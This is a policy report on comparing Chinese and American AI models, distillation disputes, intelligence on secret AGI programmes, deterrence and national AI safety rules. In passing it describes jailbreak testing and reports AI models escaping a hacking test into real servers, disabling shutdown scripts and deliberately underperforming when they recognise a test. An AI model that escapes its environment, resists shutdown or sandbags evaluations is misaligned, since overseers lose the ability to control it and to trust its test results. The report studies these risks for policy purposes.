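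Evaluators also test jailbreaks, which are ways of phrasing a request so that a model ignores its safeguards. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most such requests about hacking, even with a jailbreak, but it never refused in ten exercises that required it to build a working attack with no openly malicious purpose. The joint testers also found Kimi K3 willing to build such attacks. Anyone who downloads a model can remove its refusals altogether, so these tests show only how easily a user could misuse it through prompts.

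The language of a test can also affect the result. When Kimi K2 Thinking was asked politically sensitive questions in Chinese, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points, compared with only 7 per cent in English. An evaluator who tested it only in English would have missed most of the censorship.

### What can go wrong with a test

A model may have seen published benchmark questions and their answers in its training data, a problem known as contamination. Private tests such as PortBench reduce this risk, but outsiders cannot check their questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Contamination could explain the difference, but GLM-5.2 may simply be worse at the kind of work PortBench tests.

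An evaluator can also fail to get a model's best performance. CAISI's staff used a special prompt from Z.ai for mathematics questions, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower. UK AISI made no special effort to tune the open models and thinks it slightly underestimated them. Scores can vary even between reports involving the same organisation. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench in CAISI's own report and 24 per cent in the joint report two weeks later. A difference of a few points between two evaluators is therefore weak evidence about the models.

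Unreleased models are a larger problem for anyone monitoring an AGI programme. Both institutes date models by their release, but a company may have had a model for months before that. If American companies hold their models back for longer than Chinese ones do, the real gap between laboratories is wider than the measured one. If a Chinese laboratory kept its best system for internal research, the real gap could be narrower.

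Finally, CAISI's parent department promotes American AI and controls exports to China. When CAISI published the DeepSeek results, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". CAISI's choice of test conditions can also favour American products. In its security tests of GLM-5.2, it left the American companies' filters on but added none to the Chinese models. This is realistic for a company that runs a downloaded model itself, but it compares a complete American service with a Chinese model alone.

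Even so, CAISI's measurements look more reliable than Lutnick's statement might suggest. CAISI has published results that are awkward for American companies, including V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking. UK AISI reached the same four-month estimate for GLM-5.2's hacking ability using different tasks. Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together, so an evaluation from a country outside the rivalry would be a stronger check.

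### Did the laboratory do the research itself?

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, makes even an accurate score hard to interpret. A Chinese laboratory that reached its results through its own research could probably keep improving without American models. If it relied on distillation instead, its lag might partly reflect the time needed to copy American models, and the gap could widen once American companies blocked the copying.

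On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. They called this copying, known as distillation, "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models*. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* describes how the companies allegedly hid their requests with fraudulent accounts, resellers who remove customer details, and prompts that make a model reconstruct its hidden reasoning. The agencies were more cautious about Beijing's role, saying only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness".

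Much of the pressure for an investigation came from OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the accused companies. In February 2026 Anthropic said that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, according to Caixin's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). Just Security attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. DeepSeek's share was therefore fairly small, but it allegedly used its exchanges efficiently, by having Claude grade answers from DeepSeek's own model and using the grades as rewards in training. Anthropic's evidence comes from its customer records, which outsiders cannot inspect.

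The amount of copied text helps to show what distillation could have done. The agencies spoke of billions of text fragments. Even 100 billion would be less than 1 per cent of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek says it trained V3, so copying cannot have replaced the main training run. Later training needs far less material. DeepSeek reported using about 800,000 worked examples in one stage of making R1, and a few million good answers from a stronger model could make a large difference at that point. The agencies' word "core" is therefore plausible for reasoning and coding skills, but not for a whole model.

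DeepSeek's own account mainly covers how it trained the base version of V3. In a passage quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the company said it used ordinary web pages and e-books. It acknowledged that some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models but said it had not intentionally included such material in the final phase of that training run. This could be true even if DeepSeek copied American models later, when it turned V3 into R1.

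Beijing has both denied the accusations and defended the practice. A Chinese Ministry of Commerce spokesperson said on 27 July that the claims lacked evidence and ignored the extremely short interval between American and Chinese releases (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). The timing argument has some force for Kimi K3, which appeared in mid-July. The agencies say Moonshot trained it partly on the output of Anthropic's Fable 5, which appeared only in June. But a few weeks may be enough for the later stages of training, when, according to Caixin, the agencies believe Moonshot used the data.

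The ministry answered the September accusations the next day. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened "resolute countermeasures", according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). Some American companies partly agree. In July Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and others urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with unauthorised copying. They have commercial reasons for this view, but developers do routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones. An analyst judging the Chinese companies' research ability does not need to know whether they had permission, though that matters legally.

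Performance on unusual tasks may help show whether a model was distilled, meaning trained on another model's answers. A laboratory can copy only the answers the other model will give, and public American models often refuse to write working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason for K3's weak results on ExploitBench, but Moonshot may also just have trained K3 less on hacking. Better evidence would come from watching whether Chinese laboratories kept pace after American companies cut off the copying.

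One of the agencies' proposed defences could spoil foreign tests of American models. They suggested that companies secretly alter their answers to suspected distillers, while informing legitimate researchers. A foreign evaluator that sends thousands of automated questions from an ordinary account may look much like a distiller. It could then receive deliberately worse answers and understate the model's abilities in its report.

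### If China closes its models

China may also make its models harder to test. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 7 July 2026 that the Commerce Ministry had been discussing limits on foreign access with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Nusca's *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (2026) notes that the talks covered both open and closed models, including some that the companies had not yet released. Trivium thought Beijing wanted the kind of control over dangerous systems that Washington was developing with American companies.

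Two weeks later the Financial Times reported a more specific idea, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). Foreigners could still use the most advanced models online but could no longer download their weights. Regulators were still consulting companies then, and it is unclear whether they have since decided. On 9 September the ministry was still citing the openness of Chinese models in its argument with Washington, which would have been awkward if it had just restricted them. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* pointed out that closing the models would weaken Beijing's offer of cheap AI to poorer countries.

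The Kimi K3 test gives some idea of what evaluators would lose if only online access remained. The two institutes tested K3 before Moonshot had published its weights, and the way the company hosted it meant they could run only some of their hacking tests. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models. When evaluators have only online access, the developer can also see the questions, change the model between tests or close the evaluator's account. Evaluators could not remove the safeguards to test what the model can do without them, or study its internal workings.

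If China also ended online access, evaluators could retest the models they had already downloaded, but for new models they would have little beyond the developers' own scores. For V4 Pro, the developer's scores implied a lag of two months, while CAISI measured a lag of eight months.

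## How far can a warning about a secret programme be trusted?

A single warning about a secret AGI programme is more likely to be wrong than right, unless the programme was already quite probable or the source is exceptionally good. Two warnings from independent sources are far more credible, but agencies have sometimes mistaken several versions of one report for independent confirmation.

A secret programme could be a hidden data centre or an unreleased model at a well-known company. Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec told The Cipher Brief that China runs models that are not publicly available. To judge them, a foreign government would need information that their developers do not publish.

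### What secret sources can add

A human source inside a laboratory could report things no satellite can show, such as an unreleased model's test scores or the director's decision to move half the chips to a new project. Scher and Thiergart list spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers, interviews and breaking into the project's computers as ways to learn what a secret model can do. They consider models that an organisation uses only internally harder to monitor than those it offers to customers.

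Intercepted messages can show who gave an order and when. Even if an agency cannot read them, a sudden increase in traffic between a laboratory and a ministry may show that they have begun to work together. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) adds financial intelligence, which could pick up payments for rented chips or new staff. But intercepted messages can mislead, because people exaggerate to their superiors even in private, and a laboratory that suspects it is being overheard can send false messages.

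Defectors can explain how an organisation works and which of its public statements are untrue. But their knowledge goes out of date once they leave, and an employer with strict secrecy rules will have told them only about their own part of the work. They may also want money or asylum, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Scher proposes asylum for whistleblowers' families and rewards modelled on an American scheme for reporting financial crime, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Such offers would probably bring in more genuine informants and more invented stories. Investigators could not rely on polygraphs to tell them apart, because scientists have not established that polygraphs work as a screening tool.

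Few people can advance frontier AI, which helps spies. Scher roughly estimates that there are thousands or tens of thousands, few enough for an agency to notice if a group of specialists stopped publishing and moved to the same city. This advantage will shrink if AI systems take over more of the research, because a secret project will then need fewer people who could reveal it.

Even a well-placed source may not know what a government intends, because its leaders may not yet have decided what to do with a successful model. They can also change a data centre's purpose in an afternoon, although building it takes a year or more. The Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery* describes how the United States struggled to understand both the capabilities and the intentions behind Israel's nuclear programme, even though the two countries were on friendly terms.

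Even insiders can be unsure how capable a programme's models are. An honest engineer could report a disappointing result a week before a colleague found a better way to run the same model.

### Four historical warnings

Four cases from the history of weapons intelligence show how analysts came to overestimate or underestimate a rival. The cases are famous partly because the analysts were wrong, so they are not evidence of how often warnings fail in general.

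During the Second World War, Allied scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. Chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission in 1938, and Germany still had Werner Heisenberg, one of the world's best physicists. But the German army gave up control of the project in 1942, having concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The Allies had judged the threat from their own progress and from what German scientists were able to do. They also had good reason to assume the worst, because underestimating Germany could have been disastrous.

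By early 1944 British analysts had largely concluded that the German atomic bomb effort was small, but the Americans wanted stronger proof. They got it that November, when a scientific intelligence team found German physicists' papers in Strasbourg. Even so, in December the American wartime intelligence service sent an agent, Moe Berg, to a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich with a pistol and orders to shoot Heisenberg if he indicated that a German bomb was close. Berg heard no such indication and did not shoot.

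The comparison with AI fails on physical effort, because Germany had not begun to build the huge plants it would have needed, whereas leading AI companies already own much of the equipment for a larger project. The Allies also settled the question by capturing documents during an invasion, which no government can count on doing in China or the United States.

The "missile gap" of the late 1950s rested on American estimates that the Soviet Union might have as many as 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. In September 1961 the intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably lower. Analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could produce and assumed that Moscow would build that many. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake by boasting about his missiles, and the US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its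 own, consistently gave the highest figures. Photographs from the first spy satellites did most to correct the error.

An analyst who treats China's stock of chips as a measure of its AGI effort risks making the same mistake. Satellites could settle the argument about missiles because launch sites were large and had only one purpose. A photograph of a data centre, however, does not show what its chips are computing, and a developer can copy a finished model to another site without building anything.

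**The Soviet biological weapons programme.** In this case, Western experts underestimated a real programme. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then greatly expanded its work on such weapons, partly through Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. Western agencies suspected a violation, especially after an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979. Moscow blamed contaminated meat, and some respected American scientists found this plausible. The agencies did not grasp the size of the programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989.

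Biopreparat stayed hidden because its laboratories looked like ordinary medical and industrial ones. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) repeats the observation that a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. A computing cluster can similarly serve commercial customers or a secret military project, but a cluster is much easier to find than a fermenter because it needs thousands of scarce chips and a lot of electricity. Moscow also kept Biopreparat secret to conceal a treaty violation. No treaty forbids building AGI, so governments and companies have less reason to deny that they are trying.

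In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found that Iraq had destroyed its stocks years earlier and had not restarted nuclear work. The agencies were wrong partly because they had underestimated Iraq before. After the 1991 war, according to the Stimson Center, United Nations inspectors had uncovered a vast secret nuclear weapons programme there. Analysts were determined not to miss another one, and they tended to treat missing evidence as a sign of successful concealment.

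American intelligence agencies also relied too heavily on an Iraqi defector in Germany, code-named Curveball, who invented a story about mobile biological laboratories. Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council in February 2003 that the story had four sources, but a later American inquiry found that nearly all the information came from Curveball. German intelligence controlled access to him and passed on his claims, so the American agencies had little chance to question him before the war.

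Iraq was a poor and isolated country that turned out to have no programme. China and the United States openly have large AI industries, so the question is usually how advanced an unreleased model is, rather than whether any work exists. That question has more possible answers, and even a successful search of a building might not settle it.

### How much should an alarm change an estimate?

Bayes' rule shows how to combine a new warning with what an analyst already believed. Suppose a government considers 1,000 organisations and thinks that 5 per cent of them, or 50, are hiding an AGI programme. Its warning system detects 80 per cent of real programmes, so it raises 40 correct alarms. It also raises a false alarm for 10 per cent of the other 950, which makes 95. Of the 135 alarms, only 40 are correct:

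probability of a programme after one alarm = 40 / (40 + 95) ≈ 30 per cent.

The false alarms outnumber the correct ones even though the system is fairly accurate, simply because most of the organisations have nothing to hide.

Suppose a second system is just as accurate and makes its errors independently of the first. It raises an alarm for 32 of the 40 real programmes and, on average, 9.5 of the 95 innocent organisations. The probability that an organisation flagged by both systems has a secret programme rises to 32 / 41.5, or about 77 per cent.

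If the second source only repeats the first, as many of the reports about Iraq's mobile laboratories did, the probability stays at 30 per cent. Partial copying is harder to notice. If the second source repeats the first source half the time and judges independently the other half, it confirms 36 of the 40 correct warnings but also about 52 of the 95 false ones, and the probability rises only to 41 per cent. The table gives the results for different starting estimates.

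| Estimate before any alarm | After one alarm | After a second, independent alarm | If the second source copies half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 7 per cent | 39 per cent | 12 per cent |
| 5 per cent | 30 per cent | 77 per cent | 41 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 67 per cent | 94 per cent | 77 per cent |

An agency can sometimes check whether its sources are repeating one another by asking each how they learned something. But allied agencies often conceal their sources even from each other, so two agencies could rely on the same engineer without realising it. It is safer to combine different kinds of evidence, such as an employee's account of a new computing cluster and an unexplained rise in the site's electricity use.

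The absence of a warning is also evidence. If a system that detects 80 per cent of programmes raises no alarm, the probability that a secret programme exists falls from 5 per cent to about 1 per cent. If the system detects only 30 per cent, the probability falls only to 4 per cent. Analysts therefore need to know how good their system is before they can interpret an absence of warnings. Nobody knows this for AGI, because there is no record of past successes and failures from which to calculate the rates.

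Some officials recommend skipping this step. The Washington Times (2025) quoted Mr Kuiken at a CNAS event as saying of China, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain", and adding that Americans should always assume so. This may be sensible advice for protecting American secrets, but it is a flawed method of estimation because no finding could count against it. The same fault damaged the work on Iraq.

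*Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* argues that a high-security complex in south-west Beijing could conceal a data centre for AGI. It cites Financial Times reports that the site covers about 1,500 acres and shows signs of underground construction. The complex could hide a data centre, but a military headquarters would also be large, guarded and partly underground. Since these features are about as likely without an AGI programme as with one, they should barely change the estimated probability that such a programme exists. Evidence of chip deliveries or unusually large cooling equipment would change it much more.

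### How long could a project stay hidden?

Published estimates deal mostly with how much computing power a country could hide, and less with how long it could hide it. The most specific comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that has proposed Plan A, a verified agreement between the United States and China. According to a passage quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the group thinks China could secretly acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing power by the time the agreement began (80 per cent confidence interval).

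The estimate assumes that China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement and does it competently, and that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently. It also assumes that American agencies fail to obtain "unambiguous evidence", a demanding standard. They might receive several ambiguous warnings long before they had such evidence, so the estimate does not mean the project would go unnoticed.

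Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast discussion of the plan, report that about 99 per cent of AI computing power is in large data centres that countries could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with open ones. This concentration helps monitors only if owners declare their data centres and let others check what they are used for. Owners currently have no duty to do either, so a company can run a secret project in a publicly known data centre.

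A hidden site could still be large enough to matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites research suggesting that satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. At 40 per cent utilisation, 10,000 H100s could perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, nearly as many as Meta used to train Llama 3.1. That is well below today's largest runs, but algorithmic progress steadily increases what a developer can do with that much compute. The paper also finds that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Most may belong to small cloud companies, but nobody can rule out a hidden cluster among them.

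Research needs much less equipment than a full training run. Scher cites a finding that developers used fewer than eight H100-equivalents to make about half of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, and he knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models. A project that had to test its ideas at full size would need more chips and be easier to detect.

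Splitting a secret project into many small sites creates other risks of exposure. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, considers a network of tens of thousands of small sites that technicians have to visit for setup and maintenance. MIRI thinks it would be impossible to guarantee that no technician reported the network, but it assumes a treaty that rewards and protects whistleblowers. Without one, a technician would have less reason to risk reporting it and might not know that the equipment was for anything unusual.

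Secret weapons programmes have stayed hidden for very different lengths of time. Biopreparat concealed the scale of its work for about 15 years. The Insider says that Iran's enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow remained undisclosed for six to seven years. This seems too long for Natanz, which an Iranian opposition group exposed in 2002, about two years after construction is thought to have begun. American officials also said they had known about Fordow for years before they announced it in 2009. The Manhattan Project was secret from the public until 1945, but Soviet intelligence had sources inside it. How long a programme stays hidden therefore depends on who is looking for it and whether they disclose what they find.

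Even good detection may be too slow for AI. If, hypothetically, an agency has a 10 per cent chance of discovering a project in any given month, the project has only a 28 per cent chance of going unnoticed for a year, but about a 70 per cent chance of completing a 100-day training run unnoticed. Daley writes that discovering a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but does not serve as a warning.

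### What could a government do with the warning?

How certain a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. In simple terms, acting makes sense if

probability × benefit if the warning is true > (1 − probability) × harm if it is false.

If acting on a correct warning would do as much good as acting on a false one would do harm, the government should act once the probability that the warning is correct exceeds 50 per cent. If the harm would be nine times the good, it should act only when the probability exceeds 90 per cent. These thresholds depend on estimates of benefit and harm, which the calculation does not provide. As Daley observes, technical evidence limits the range of reasonable views, but political leaders decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

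Protecting its own systems is the easiest choice for a government to justify, because better laboratory security and repairs to weak computer networks are useful even if the secret programme does not exist. A report circulated inside the Trump White House concluded that all the new American AI data centres were exposed to Chinese spying, according to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. A government that has just learned of a rival's secret project should also consider that the rival may have stolen part of it.

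Negotiation also takes few resources, but a government that asks about a specific site can reveal how it found the site. The nuclear system partly solves this problem. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that national intelligence agencies voluntarily give tips to international inspectors, who then investigate suspect sites themselves. No international body can do this for AI, so a government would have to confront the other side directly or keep the information to itself.

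Restricting supplies works slowly, because new export controls don't affect the chips a secret project already has. If the warning is false, the controls hurt ordinary companies. They are most useful when the project depends on regular deliveries of foreign equipment. An agency may be able to learn whether it does from customs records or a human source.

A government could also accelerate its own programme. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated that an American national project could bring forward the growth of training runs by two years. If the warning were wrong, the government would have spent a very large sum racing a programme that did not exist. It might also bring about the programme it feared, since the rival would see a sudden American expansion and could reasonably respond with its own.

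### Mutual assured AI malfunction

The most drastic proposal is to threaten interference. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) call their version "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety and Schmidt used to run Google. Wang is the executive who told Trump to win the "AI War", but here he and his co-authors oppose a Manhattan Project for AGI, partly because it would alarm China.

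They start from the claim that a race for dominance through AI endangers every state. If one state lost control of a superintelligent system, others would suffer too, and if it kept control, it could threaten their survival. Rivals would therefore have a strong motive to stop it, and they would have the means because AI projects depend on complicated, exposed equipment. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and go as far as bombing data centres. A government that expected such interference would hesitate to seek dominance. The three think this situation already exists and that governments should make it more stable, for instance by explaining how they would respond to particular provocations.

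MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim would retaliate. Retaliation follows an attack that everyone can recognise, but under MAIM a state has to act before its rival succeeds, based on its judgement of what the rival is building. With the two independent alarms in the earlier example, almost one attack in four would hit a country that had no secret programme.

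Jason Ross Arnold's main criticism in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) is that governments would struggle to tell what a rival is doing. They would have to rely on signs such as chips and data centres, which may not reveal an advance in algorithms and can make ordinary commercial work look threatening. A sudden advance could also happen too quickly for them to respond. Deterrence would be weak if a state thought it could hide its project, and dangerous if its rival often raised false alarms. Beijing can also learn more about American data centres from public records than Washington can about Chinese ones.

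Supporters can reply that deterrence does not require perfect monitoring. A government might abandon a very expensive project if it faced even a moderate chance of losing it. Spies inside a laboratory could also learn things that satellites cannot detect, and sabotaging one training run is far less provocative than an air raid. This reply is most convincing for a project that takes years and employs thousands of people, and much weaker for a small team whose work looks like ordinary research.

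Critics also doubt that an attack would stay limited. The victim might be a nuclear power unable to tell whether a failed cooling system was an accident, sabotage or the start of a wider war. Many data centres serve hospitals and banks as well as AI developers. There is also no obvious moment to strike, because the evidence is weakest early on, when an attack might achieve most, and by the time the evidence is strong the model may already exist in several places. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of expert papers from Perry World House, examines whether this ambiguous period before AGI is more dangerous than the race itself.

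Even a successful attack might gain little time. Epoch AI finds that quarterly sales of AI computing power are growing 2.5-fold a year. If a country's stock of chips grew at that rate, an attack that destroyed 90 per cent of it would set the country back only about eight months, provided deliveries continued. Rebuilding data centres could take longer, and an attacker that also cut off the supply of chips could cause a much longer delay. But the victim could also take the surviving chips from ordinary companies and give them all to its leading laboratory, creating the concentrated national programme that the attack was supposed to prevent.

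### Rehearsing the decision

CNAS recommends that American officials hold an exercise on when and how they would try to prevent China from building AGI. Jacob Stokes of CNAS has said that agencies including the Pentagon and the National Security Agency should start to assess what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, such as strikes on Chinese data centres. Setting a standard of evidence in advance would make it harder for officials to lower it during a crisis. The agencies would also learn which information they lack.

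RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, already runs similar exercises. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes exercises in which participants face a national crisis involving advanced AI and discuss it with a simulated National Security Advisor. RAND's *Infinite Potential* report on another scenario, in which rogue AI agents carry out a global cyberattack, found that participants wanted "very different and mutually incompatible responses" depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the agents themselves.

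People in an exercise risk nothing by recommending a strike, so their choices are a poor forecast of what a president would do. Their choices are better evidence of which facts change people's minds. In RAND's cyberattack exercise, the decisive fact was who had carried out the attack. An exercise about a secret AGI programme should include versions in which the warning is false, without telling the players. If players recommend the same action whether the warning is true or false, they are not waiting for enough evidence.

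## How do safety rules for advanced AI differ between countries?

As of December 2026, the European Union has the strongest binding law on the dangers of frontier models. China's binding rules mainly regulate the output of public chatbots, while its official warnings about loss of control are non-binding guidance. The US government relies on voluntary cooperation, although California has its own law. The United Kingdom and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which has its own model developers, have no comparable law.

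The table shows what applies to a company that develops a frontier model. "Voluntary" means that the company can refuse without breaking the law.

| Question | China | United States | European Union | United Kingdom | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is anything required before training? | No permission, but public services need lawful training data | No | Notice to the Commission once a model is certain to exceed 10²⁵ FLOP | No | No |
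| Before internal use? | No | California: large developers must plan for the risks and report on them | Unclear if the model never reaches the market | No | No |
| Before release? | Security assessment and registration of public services | Federal: voluntary early access. California: published safety framework and report | Risk assessment, safeguards and documentation | Voluntary testing | No |
| Who tests? | Developer or a hired firm, with checks by the regulator | Developer, and federal agencies by agreement | Developer, and the Commission if it chooses | Developer, and UK AISI by agreement | Developer |
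| Must incidents be reported? | Illegal content and serious network incidents | California: critical safety incidents | Serious incidents | Only under general laws, such as data protection | Only under general laws |
| Can the state stop a system? | Yes, if it serves the public | No dedicated federal power | Yes, within the EU market | No dedicated power | Yes, mainly through ownership |
| Loss of control or content? | Binding rules: content. Guidance: both | California: loss of control and other catastrophes. Federal order: hacking | Both, with loss of control a named risk | Voluntary tests cover loss of control, and the law covers online content | Mainly content |

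None of these governments requires a company to get permission before it starts training a model. Most duties begin at release, although a model can do damage during testing. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI had not yet released one of them, as Zhong Yan noted in a commentary for the website of *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal.

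### What a Chinese company must do before it launches a chatbot

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exempt research and internal use, so a Chinese company can train a model and use it internally without registering it. Before launch, any service that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, which includes almost any general chatbot, must undergo a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

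A national standard that took effect in November 2025 explains how to carry out the assessment. The company, or a firm it hires, tests the model on at least 1,000 questions from a prepared bank, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions. To stop a model from passing by refusing everything, the standard lets it refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted questions. Provincial officials review the results and can question the model themselves.

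The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subversion, ethnic discrimination and theft of trade secrets, but not loss of control. Its pass marks would also be far too low for that risk, because a model that behaved acceptably 99.9 per cent of the time could still try to escape its controls in one task out of 1,000. The standard is formally a recommendation, but a company that ignored it would struggle to register its service.

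After launch, the company must remove illegal output, retrain the model to prevent more of it, and report the problem. The authorities can order it to suspend the service. Separate rules require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents, usually within four hours. These rules might apply if an AI system broke into a network, though officials wrote them for ordinary hacking and technical failures.

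### The AI Safety Governance Framework

Loss of control appears mainly in the AI Safety Governance Framework. Technical Committee 260 (TC260), the national cybersecurity standards committee, published it in September 2024 and has updated it every September since. According to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), research institutes and companies helped draft the latest version under the CAC's guidance. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes the annual updates as a way for the CAC to keep its influence over AI policy.

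China's warnings have become more concrete. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that the 2024 version did not rule out a future AI that would copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added that such an AI might emerge after a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control one of its principles. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) called that version a comprehensive statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks.

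TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) includes behaviour that developers have already reported in its list of the technical weaknesses of today's models. Some models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, some deliberately performed worse when they recognised a test, and some broke out of a test environment into real systems. TC260 writes in the preface that AI has begun to improve itself, and that people may lose the ability to predict or control how fast it develops. It also calls for research into common principles for dealing with catastrophic risks.

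In the framework, TC260 also names promoting innovation as the first priority and counts foreign export controls as a risk to China's supply of chips and software. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so a single document can naturally cover a model that doesn't follow instructions, a stolen password and an American trade restriction. English readers who see only "AI safety" in the title may expect a narrower document.

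The framework is not legally binding by itself. *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework*, a summary by the law firm Haynes Boone, described the first version as non-binding guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar, said the same of version 3.0 in an interview published in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), but added that regulators could use it as a yardstick when they supervise companies. A developer that ignored it would therefore break no law, but the CAC might judge it less favourably.

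China may next adopt binding rules on AI agents. In May 2026 the CAC and two other government bodies issued a policy that names "operational loss of control" as a risk, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, another version of the same Reuters report. Under the policy, developers are to improve how they detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and to leave final decisions to users. China has also begun drafting a mandatory national standard for agent safety. Brian Tse of Concordia AI, a research group based in Beijing and Singapore, said it would be the first of its kind in the world. Its value for AGI will depend on whether it covers agents that a company uses only in its own laboratory.

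### Official Chinese warnings about catastrophe

China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in early 2025. It links existing universities, laboratories and state-backed institutes, and mainly represents China in discussions abroad. It cannot demand a model for testing or block a release. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, called its emergence a pivotal moment but expected it to face substantial challenges at home. Geopolitechs predicted that a new world AI body would replace it as China's main channel for AI safety. China has since founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and TC260's latest framework gives that organization a leading role in international work.

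Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that AI should always remain under human control. On 16 November, *Qiushi* published an official article on global AI governance by Qing Yuan, which states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

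Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, considers the *Qiushi* article's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The same post notes that some Chinese readers take the key phrase more loosely, as an "intelligence burst", and that others may see the article as the journal's own view. *Qiushi* guides officials on the Party's thinking, so they are likely to notice the article, but the article creates no legal duty and does not call for slower development.

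The warning is one sentence in a long passage about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing uses these dangers to argue that no country can manage AI alone, then blames "individual countries" for export controls and exclusive clubs. China's diplomats had made the same case for two years. An editor could therefore have included the warning to strengthen that argument, although the argument would have worked without mentioning human survival.

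Chinese officials have been much less alarmed about AI when Americans propose slowing down. On 14 September a foreign ministry spokesman called such proposals "fearmongering", Mint reported. A day later his colleague Guo Jiakun urged governments to "promptly strengthen safeguards" to keep AI under control, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026). The two statements are compatible if Beijing wants safeguards without a pause. Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, took roughly that position at a forum in Hong Kong. He opposed limits on AI progress in general but accepted them for systems that might exceed their design or change their own goals, according to TASS, which cited the South China Morning Post.

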